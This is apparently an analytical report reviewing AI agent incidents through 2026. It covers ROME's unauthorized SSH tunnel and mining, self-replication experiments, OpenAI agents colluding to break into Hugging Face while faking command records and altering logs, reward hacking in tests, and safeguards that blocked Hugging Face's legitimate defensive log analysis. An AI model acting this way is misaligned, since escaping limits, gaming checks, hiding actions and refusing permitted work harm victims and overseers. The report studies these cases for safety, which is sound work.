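The agents in those tests misbehaved because somebody had attacked or tricked them. Self-directed misbehaviour, in which an agent causes harm in pursuing a goal nobody gave it, is much harder to find. The strongest candidate among open-weight agents comes from the training of ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team reported that an agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The agent's commands probably caused both, but the team has published too little to show why the agent issued them.

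### What the team reported

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026), a long technical report, describes the incident in two paragraphs. The rest mostly explains how the team built and tested ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.

An Alibaba Cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach Alibaba's internal network. Others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or a break-in.

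The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent start the steps that led to the traffic. The task instructions didn't include these steps, and the agent didn't need them to complete the tasks.

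The team writes that the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an external address and used it, the act that alarmed them most. SSH is the standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block connections from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the machine on the inside opens the connection, and traffic can then come back in through it. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency.

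The match in timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent learning to work on a command line calls tools and runs code in nearly every episode. Any program that ran in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it works, would have coincided with tool use. The model's logs are much better evidence because they can show which command came just before the traffic, but the team doesn't reproduce any of the commands.

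### How training could lead to this

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. ROME received a positive score only when its code passed all of a task's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. The score didn't depend on what else the agent had done, so an agent that solved the task and also opened a tunnel would have received the same score as one that only solved the task.

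Training would then have reinforced the tunnel too. Wang and colleagues divided each attempt into chunks that usually ended with a tool call, and weighted each chunk by

G = γ^Δ × R

where R is the score for the whole attempt, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ were 0.95, a tunnel opened ten chunks before a successful finish would get about 60 percent of the full credit, whether or not it had helped. Over enough attempts this should even out, since useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes. It can still matter for a while if successes are rare.

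Faulty tests can make the problem worse. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, a summary of a post by team members He, Wang and Li (2026), about 40 percent of the early computer-generated tasks had incomplete or incorrect tests. An agent could pass some of these tests without doing the task, and training would have rewarded whatever else it had done. The team later added checks to remove such tasks.

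The team also sometimes broke the agent's environment on purpose, so it had to find the fault and recover. This is a sensible way to train a robust coding agent, but it rewards getting around obstacles. The sandbox software restricted outgoing connections, and an agent that couldn't download something might have treated the restriction as another fault and used a tunnel to get around it, as programmers do with network problems. If so, the tunnel was a malfunction. But the team had removed tasks that relied on unreliable outside services, so the agent should seldom have needed the internet, which counts against this explanation.

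The mining is harder to explain as a workaround. Coins don't help code pass a test, and mining uses up processing power. Even the slow stage of training, when agents attempt their tasks, lasted only a few hundred seconds, so an agent would have had almost no time to earn or spend anything. The scoring could have reinforced mining by accident, but it didn't reward earning money.

### Did the agent want anything?

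Wang and colleagues call the acts "instrumental side effects" of training but never explain what the acts were instrumental to. Safety researchers use "instrumental" for goals, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, that would help an agent with almost any final goal. The phrase therefore encourages the self-directed reading, that the agent sought money and outside access for some purpose of its own, even though a side effect isn't a goal.

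ROME's limited abilities also make a long-term plan less likely. The finished model solved about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. It could certainly have run the few commands needed to open a tunnel or start a miner, but funding itself over many episodes would have been far beyond what it had shown it could do. The team also cleaned up the environment before each attempt, so an agent that mined coins in one episode would normally have known nothing about them in the next.

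Tom's Hardware offers random exploration as the explanation. A model in training picks its actions partly by chance because it needs some variety to discover better ones. This fits the irregular timing of the alerts. But chance explains a single odd command better than it explains mining, which requires a suitable program and usually an account to receive the coins. An agent is unlikely to put these together at random, one step at a time.

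However, the agent could have reproduced the whole sequence from its training data. ROME was trained on material that included code from about a million GitHub repositories and command-line sessions from developer forums, some of them about system administration. Public code like this includes many tunnelling scripts and mining programs. A model trained on such a script may reproduce it in the wrong place, including any account address in it. The Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's ransom note may also have come from training data.

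Contaminated data would explain the mining even more simply. Criminals hide miners in software packages, and an agent that installs one of these packages inadvertently starts the miner. The logs would then show the agent initiating the step that led to the mining, as the team describes. Instructions in a file in a task's repository could also have hijacked the agent. The team evidently took this danger seriously, because its later tests included malicious files and vulnerable packages.

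An outside intruder was a reasonable first suspicion. Trend Micro had earlier found several criminal groups mining on Alibaba Cloud machines, which by default gave anyone who broke in full control. An intruder on the training servers would want to mine and to have a way back in, which would explain both acts. But neither an intruder nor an employee secretly mining on the company's hardware easily explains logs in which the agent starts the steps itself.

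The tunnel and the mining may have had different causes, and the team doesn't say whether they ever occurred in the same episode. The tunnel could plausibly have been a misguided workaround. A bad package or a copied script seems at least as likely to explain the mining as a goal of the agent's own. Malfunction, hijacking and self-directed misbehaviour all remain possible, so the case can't be classified as any one of them.

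### Which model was it?

The agent may not have been ROME. Wang and colleagues don't name the model in their account of the incident, which appears in the report's discussion of preparing training data. They say the problem arose while they were producing trajectories, the records of agents attempting tasks. They used several other models, including Claude and a much larger open-weight Qwen model, to produce trajectories for ROME to learn from.

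However, the paper also says that the team checked the alerts against reinforcement learning records, and that the behaviour emerged during that training. Claude and the large Qwen model were not being trained, so the behaviour most likely came from an early version of ROME. The evidence that an open-weight model was responsible is therefore good but not conclusive.

ROME's open weights played no part in the incident, which happened on the team's own servers before anyone outside could download the model. A company training a closed model in the same way would have run the same risk. A cloud provider's firewall detected the incident, and someone training a model on a private machine might have had no similar safeguard.

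### What the team hasn't published

Wang and colleagues write that they gathered the logs from their whole dataset and analysed them statistically, but they give no statistics. They also leave out most of what an outsider would need to choose between the explanations:

| Missing evidence | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The commands, and the agent's reasoning before them | Whether the agent was working around a fault, installing a package or following an instruction |
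| The tasks and their files | Whether mining code or hidden instructions were already there |
| The owners of the outside address and the mining account | Whether a person stood to gain |
| The number of episodes affected, and when they occurred | Whether training made the behaviour more common |
| The version of the model | Whether it was ROME at all |
| How the agent reached the graphics processors | Whether it escaped from its sandbox or already had access |

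The counts might be the most useful of these for judging the role of training. If reinforcement learning had taught the agent to mine, mining should have become more frequent as training went on. If a bad package was responsible, mining should have been concentrated in the tasks that used it.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter agent that also learned command-line work through reinforcement learning. In one test, it was supposed to break a cipher but wrote a program that read the secret key from memory. The agent called this cheating in its reasoning, then submitted the program anyway because the instructions didn't forbid it. In another, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, so it created placeholder files with the same names and made up the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero.

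The faked documents are a small but clear case of an agent covering up what it had done. Its motive is also clear, because its reasoning was about getting past the checker. It was still trying to pass the test its developers had set, and it damaged only files in the test. ROME's act was more serious, but no reasoning is available to show its motive.

### What the press added

News stories offered explanations for ROME's behavior that don't appear in the team's account. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* suggests that ROME decided computing power and money would help it with its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to the "convergent instrumental goals" that safety researchers warn about.

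Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) implies in its headline that the agent escaped before it began to mine. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also describes the agent using its "newfound freedom" to mine. The team doesn't say which came first. Live Science adds that the behaviour didn't appear during training, which seems to be a misreading. The team wrote that its first warning didn't come from the training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress, but the traffic did come from the training servers.

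Secrecy would matter for classifying the case, since hiding an act is one sign of self-directed misbehaviour. Axios says the agent mined "secretly", and OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, calls the tunnels covert. The team writes that the mining "quietly" diverted computing power, but does not report that the agent tried to hide anything. Grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a company blog post, also says the agent had access to billing accounts, which the team does not mention.

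### What changed, and what the released model does

After the incident, Wang and colleagues sorted the problems in their logs into three groups: security, staying within the limits people set, and honesty about what the agent had done. They then collected, bought and generated examples of each. An automated system worked these into ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing task that tempted the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced example solutions that avoided the trap, for later training.

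The team describes only new training data as a response to the incident. Axios reports that the team tightened the restrictions on the model, and Crypto News Australia reports that it hardened the sandboxes. The team does mention limits on each sandbox's network access, but as a feature of its software rather than a response to the incident. It doesn't report how often the agent broke the rules before and after the new training, so outsiders can't tell whether the training worked.

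An early version of *ROME-30B-A3B*, FutureLivingLab's description of the model on Hugging Face, listed ROME's weights as "coming soon". The weights are now available, and FutureLivingLab describes the model as "rigorously aligned and red-teamed" against unauthorised access and unsafe use of tools. The description includes performance scores but no safety results.

There is no known report of the released model opening tunnels or mining. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people may be using the downloadable version. Hugging Face counted 62 downloads in a month, and no hosting company on the site offered the model. The team says it has also run ROME stably in its own coding product, but "stably" may not refer to safety. Anyone could test the released weights on similar tasks in a monitored sandbox and count the forbidden connections. Finding none could mean that the safety training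 worked, or that the original cause was in the team's data and servers.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security company Irregular, describes a less ambiguous case from a laboratory. A coding agent with a routine software maintenance job retrained the open-weight models that ran both the application and future copies of the agent itself, then put the new versions into use. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's refusals.

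This depended on open weights, since an agent can't retrain a model whose weights it can't access. The agent needn't have wanted to change itself, because replacing a component that performs badly is a normal part of maintenance, and Irregular found that conditions in the agent's environment made the behaviour more likely. The incident is best seen as a near miss in which an agent went far beyond what a harmless task required.

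### Can an open-weight agent copy itself?

To escape human control, an agent would probably need to copy itself to a machine its owner couldn't switch off. Self-copying is the form of misbehaviour where open weights could matter most. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains that an agent on an open-weight model has to copy the weights as well as its software, which takes a lot of computing power, while an agent on a closed model copies only its software and keeps sending requests to the provider. The agent on a closed model is easier to copy, but its copies, unlike those of an open-weight agent, depend on a provider that could cut them all off.

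In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai drew wide attention with an experiment in which they told agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to copy themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in half of its trials and the Qwen agent in nine out of ten. The agents already had access to their own weights, so they mainly had to copy the files and start a second model, and did not need to break into another computer. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves.

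These results showed that models could handle the last part of self-replication. Black, Stickland and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, divided the whole process into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on a new machine and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

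By May 2026, an open-weight agent could do much more of the work of copying itself to another computer in one run. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes agents that had to break into another computer, find login details there, transfer their weights and check that the copy could answer. An agent running on Qwen3.5-122B completed every step in 9 of 47 runs (19 percent). The smaller Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs (36 percent) but never produced a working copy. In one version of the experiment, a copy then tried to start the next one itself.

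Palisade made the job easier in several ways. According to Live in the Future, a website that examined the experiment, the researchers explicitly told the agents to replicate and let every command run without human approval. Each target had a known kind of weakness and graphics processors good enough to run the model. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find such machines itself. It would also have to transfer a very large file, since Qwen3.5-122B takes up 244 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

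Smaller models would remove some of these obstacles. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap devices such as television boxes. They found that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, could already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

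Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and think small models able to spread this way could follow soon after. They estimate that the number of copies would double in a matter of days. Under the generous assumptions that it doubled every three days and the copies never ran out of devices, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. The forecast comes from a company that sells closed models, but it's specific enough that other researchers can check it soon.

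### Ability and inclination

When an agent copies itself because a researcher told it to, the result shows that the agent can replicate, just as a successful attack on a test network shows that it can hack. It provides very little evidence about whether the agent would try to replicate without being asked, while doing an unrelated task such as sorting mail.

Palisade's success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable in a test of ability, since a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. But refusals are evidence about inclination, so the rates don't measure how likely the agent is to replicate, even when someone orders it to.

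*Dive into the Agent Matrix* comes closer to testing inclination. In one of its scenarios, the system running the agent is marked for deletion and gradually shrinks, and the agent succeeds if it creates at least one new copy. The agent's motive can still be unclear, because an agent that looks after servers might restore a shrinking service as ordinary maintenance, whether or not that service is the agent itself. A better test would give the agent an unrelated job, leave copying possible but unnecessary, and compare its behavior when the threatened service is its own with its behavior when the service belongs to another program.

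The ability to self-replicate matters even if no agent ever replicates without being told to. A criminal could give the instruction once, and the copies could continue without further help. This would be human-directed misuse, but stopping the criminal would no longer stop the agents.

### Has it happened outside a test?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an open-weight agent copied itself or kept itself running outside a test. The research from late 2026 still concerns experiments, and in October Zhou and Freeman described replication across everyday devices as something that might become possible.

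Some known agents had part of what an agent would need to copy itself to another system and keep running there. The agent in Symantec's decoy was built to run on other people's model servers, so it could have kept going without paying for a model. But its operators had designed it that way, and the decoy provided no evidence that it ever moved its own weights. MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours without a break, but it used its operator's accounts. Agents on closed models have reached real systems during tests. OpenAI's did so at Hugging Face, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's did too. But reaching a system is different from installing a copy that keeps itself running there.

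ROME's cryptocurrency mining would be the closest case if the agent had been mining to pay for its own computing. For that, it would have needed an account it controlled and a way to spend the coins, and the team mentions neither.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no large outbreak has occurred. A program that kept breaking into new machines would eventually hit decoys like Symantec's, and copying many gigabytes to cheap devices would slow the devices down or show up in network records. The lack of a confirmed case is much weaker evidence that no small outbreak of a handful of copies has occurred, because an owner who found a strange program using up the graphics processor would most likely take it for an ordinary cryptocurrency miner and delete it.

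## Have agents on closed models done worse?

Agents on closed models have done worse, judging by the public record. In July 2026, agents on OpenAI's closed models broke into a real company without being told to attack, and there is no confirmed case of an open-weight agent doing the same. The difference between open and closed models is much smaller for attacks that people deliberately direct. It is less clear whether closed models have the worse record because they are more inclined to misbehave or because their developers test them harder and keep better records.

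### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models were capable of. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but it could download software from a shared internal server.

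OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. On July 8 an agent that had judged its task unsolvable began leaving messages for other agents on the shared server. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, later read about 1,300 transcripts from that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags.

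They kept going because some of them had found the ExploitGym paper online. It describes a scorer that also checks whether the agent exploited the intended flaw, so the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked to trick it. They guessed that Hugging Face might host useful material, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. They started with access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, then exploited previously unknown flaws. By July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this helped on the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

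Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker could have used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Until OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, the model was unknown, and it would have been wrong to blame an open-weight one.

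### Why this is stronger evidence

ROME's developers published neither the agent's commands nor its reasoning, so several explanations for its mining remain possible. In the Hugging Face case, outside researchers could read what the agents wrote before they acted. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then continued anyway to get the solution. Nobody had told it to attack the company, and the transcripts make it unlikely that a contaminated package or an outside hijacker caused the attack.

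At least part of the incident counts as self-directed misbehaviour. Breaking rules only to finish an assigned task would be a malfunction in the terms used here, however serious, but the agents also tried to hide what they had done. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent faked the record of a command so that it appeared to run one thing while running another. Some agents also altered action logs, even though they had realised that the transcripts didn't come from those logs. Others stopped working on their own task and collected credentials for what they called the "swarm".

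The incident fell short of a revolt, since the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and, Greenblatt reports, rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The faked commands the investigators saw were all tests that a reader would easily notice. People had also created much of the situation by asking the agents to hack, training the main model to be unusually persistent and giving it tasks it perhaps couldn't solve. The outside investigation was limited because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

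### GLM-5.2 in the defence

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

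Openness mattered here because providers had blocked legitimate work and a local model allowed it to continue. Openness also helps attackers, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack-building tasks in CAISI's tests. Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials and the attacker's data to another company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, though it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

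### Other cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, and six cases from the previous six months. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes models that tried to conceal mistakes, made up data and acted without permission, all during training or evaluation. By October 16 the number of cases had reached 19. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

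In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both were misguided steps toward an assigned task, so they count as malfunctions here. The most recent case, from October 6, is more worrying because a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

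An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Based on the facts in Anthropic's account, most of these cases also look like malfunctions.

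### The Claude Code campaign

None of those incidents began with a criminal, so the best comparison for deliberate misuse is the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each operation. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

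The Claude agents came months before the known open-weight attacks of 2026 and were already at least as independent as most of the agents used in them. BOSSAI's operator had to carry results between agents by hand, and knaithe's agent, which needed less help, didn't break into anything. State-backed hackers evidently didn't need open weights to automate an attack.

The success rates are hard to compare. Many of BOSSAI's victims had left their systems exposed, whereas the Claude campaign targeted large technology companies, banks and government agencies, which were probably better defended.

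The clearest difference was in the response to the attacks. Within about ten days, Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the victims. No model provider could have done the same in the BOSSAI case, because those attacks used local models. However, outsiders can check less of Anthropic's account than of the BOSSAI case, because Anthropic published few technical details, while Taiwanese investigators had separate evidence from the victims.

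### Ability, testing or records?

Closed models' greater ability helps explain how far OpenAI's agents got. They discovered several previously unknown flaws, whereas knaithe's and BOSSAI's agents relied on known methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy of the Hugging Face attack were new. This somewhat understates how new the attack was, given the number of new flaws in OpenAI's report.

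But ability doesn't explain why an agent tries something forbidden. Spending money from a wallet whose keys are public takes little skill. Less capable models break rules too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 violated instructions when the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability.

The way developers test their models probably explains more. OpenAI ran a very large number of agents with weakened safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test on the same model with the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents normally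 get. In preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1 percent of their previous rate, which is good evidence that the test conditions mattered.

The number of runs also affects how many incidents are seen. If an agent tries to break out once in 100,000 runs, a company that runs ten million would see about a hundred attempts, while a person with one agent at home would almost certainly never see any. Outside testers also find such behaviour when they look for it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

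Training may have added to the problem. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during one of the main model's training runs, and that training rewarded some of the cheating. ROME's scoring had a similar flaw. Developers of open-weight models also train agents this way, so their servers are a likely place for more cases like ROME's.

The remaining explanation is that developers of closed models keep records and publish them. OpenAI didn't learn of three of its four October cases until August or September, and it could investigate them only because it still had the models' logs. Someone running a local model may have no logs and no reason to look. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reporting, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. A list like this will contain more cases from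 companies that disclose more.

But disclosure can't explain everything, because outsiders found some of the most serious behaviour. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a Reuters investigation that found OpenAI's agents using ten more websites as message boards, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives a slightly higher count. If an open-weight agent broke into dozens of servers, its victims could also report the break-in, even if they never learned which model was responsible. So the lack of such a case probably reflects a real difference in what has happened, while the list of smaller closed-model cases is long largely because of record-keeping.

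### Gray Swan's tracker

A fairer comparison gives every model the same tasks and records all the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, does this for 20 models, including open-weight ones. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

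| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Closed | 18.6% |
| Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Open | Among the highest rates, but below 50.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) compares cheating by closed and open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the longest lists of published incidents, made all seven of the models that cheated least. Those lists are therefore a poor guide to how the companies' released models compare with others. The two models that cheated most are also closed, so the developer seems to matter more than whether the weights are public, much as it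 did in the hijacking tests.

The low scores don't show that the model that attacked Hugging Face was safe. OpenAI never released that model and says it has since improved its training. Cheating on an office task is also much less serious than breaking into another company, and a model that avoids one could still do the other.

### What a provider can stop

People who favour closed models argue that a provider can detect misuse and end it. Anthropic did this in the Claude Code campaign, and OpenAI disabled an account it linked to knaithe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model by July 25 and moved the copies into restricted storage. Nobody could withdraw a model this way once outsiders had downloaded it. OpenAI also ran its customer safeguards on transcripts from the attack and found that they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

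The best-documented escape, however, took place on a provider's own servers, with those safeguards switched off. OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced a suspicious scan to agents in the same hacking test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the shared server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

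Both arguments are sound but apply to different situations. A provider's safeguards can protect the public from its customers, but they do much less when the provider runs the agents itself. Being able to withdraw a model is valuable in both situations. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and the developers of those models would need to find this kind of behaviour before releasing the weights. OpenAI took almost two months from the first signs to recognise it in a model it had never released.

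## How much of the record is missing?

OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because it had logs of what its agents did. When an agent runs on an open-weight model, such logs often stay with whoever ran the agent, and outsiders see them only if that person makes a mistake. The known cases are therefore not representative of all incidents.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | How it came to light | What investigators had |
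|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Ukraine's response team reported the malware | The malware and its prompts |
| PromptLock | Its makers uploaded it to a malware scanner | The malware |
| FortiGate campaign | Amazon investigated, and a blog analysed an exposed server | Tools, plans and settings |
| TencShell | The attackers left a folder open | Tools and logs |
| SecFlow | Hunt.io read files on the operator's servers | Settings and shared task files |
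| knaithe | The agent put the hacker's files online | Settings and a session log |
| BOSSAI | Acronis found the server; police followed up a quarrel with an undertaker | The agents' conversations |
| Taiwan government | Dream found an archive online | The agents' reports, without settings |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig recorded incoming commands | Commands only |
| Symantec's agent | It contacted a decoy | The agent's instructions |
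| Yue and Boyd | The owners spoke publicly | The owners' accounts and, for Yue, a screenshot |
| Shambaugh | The victim wrote a blog post | Public activity and the operator's account |
| ROME | A firewall raised an alarm | Logs that the team hasn't published |
| Kimi K3 | Evaluators noticed it cheating | Records of the test |

The Kimi K3 case dates from August. The model was supposed to complete a benchmark's defensive security tasks, but it used a gap in its sandbox to fetch the solutions from outside, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), a monthly summary for senior managers in the EU's institutions. Someone who ran the same model at home might have noticed only a good result.

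The table lists eight attack operations from 2026, from the FortiGate campaign to Symantec's agent. In six of them, investigators learned most of what they know about the AI from the attackers' own files. Paganini (2026) points out in *AI Runs the Hack* that researchers saw knaithe's campaign only because of one careless mistake. Attackers who keep their files private are mostly missing from the record.

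According to Unit 42, the hacker Knaithe took some precautions, emptying the folders of attack code after using them and setting Codex to store less. The agent caused the exposure when it responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a safer, isolated folder. Unit 42 notes that manual work would not have left these traces. Attacks by agents may therefore be easier to discover than attacks by hand, which would make agents seem more common in hacking than they are.

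If careless operators tend to be less skilled, the known attacks understate what open-weight agents could do for a more skilled operator. The same bias may also distort where attackers appear to come from. Five of the six operations with exposed files had operators who wrote in Chinese or worked from Taiwan, but Hunt.io found one of the five through servers it was already watching.

The record of accidents with personal agents has a different bias, toward people with an audience, such as Yue and Shambaugh. Someone less prominent who loses 200 emails may not tell anyone.

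### What providers and victims can see

A provider's logs survive even when an attacker deletes every copy they control. Knaithe's storage setting for Codex, for example, had no effect on OpenAI's own safety records. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* describes how Anthropic identified the Claude Code espionage campaign internally. BOSSAI used local models, so no copy of the agents' conversations would have remained if the operator had deleted them in time.

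Victims can see where an attack came from, which commands arrived and how quickly, and what changed. They normally can't see the prompts or the model's replies, which travel between the attacker's machine and the model without crossing the victim's network. LameHug was an exception because it ran on the victim's computer and contacted Hugging Face from there.

Victims also can't tell whether anyone ordered the attack. Hugging Face had extensive records of the break-in, but they didn't show that the agents had chosen the target themselves. If a local open-weight agent did the same thing, the victim would probably record an ordinary intrusion by an unknown hacker. So the lack of a confirmed case of self-directed misbehaviour by such an agent in the wild is weaker evidence that none has happened. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more broadly that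 the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

### Security companies as sources

Most of the detailed evidence about attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them, and being first to report an attack attracts customers. ESET claimed a first in AI-driven ransomware for PromptLock, and Sysdig claimed one for JADEPUFFER. Tenable calls JADEPUFFER "the first documented agentic threat actor", but elsewhere in the same article it limits the phrase to actors its own team tracked. Palo Alto Networks calls the earlier Claude Code campaign the first openly reported case of a Claude Code agent attacking multiple companies.

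These claims can all be true if each company defines its category narrowly enough. They are also about the first report of an attack, which may come long after the first attack. Tenable quotes commentator Trey Ford as saying the Taiwan intrusion was only "the first one we've heard about".

Tenable's article groups seven incidents into one "cluster" of AI systems acting "beyond the boundaries their operators intended". That description fits the closed model that escaped from a test, but not the agents run by knaithe, JADEPUFFER and the Taiwan operator, which were broadly doing what their operators wanted. The article ends with the Tenable products that customers can use against these threats.

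Often only one company has seen the evidence. Tenable acknowledges that the attribution of the Taiwan attack rests on Dream alone. But it also writes as if Taiwan's digital ministry had confirmed Dream's figures, so readers could easily mistake them for official ones.

Another figure was overstated in a similar way. Unit 42's total for knaithe included both manual and autonomous attacks, but CERT-EU reported it as an "autonomous campaign with 460 targets" and described the manual attacks as a parallel operation. This was probably a slip in summarising, since CERT-EU drew on 385 public reports for that issue and warns that its conclusions only reflect those sources.

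### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor creates its entries automatically from news stories. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. Another model writes a title and summary from the top three articles, then compares the summary with the ten most similar existing entries to decide whether to group them.

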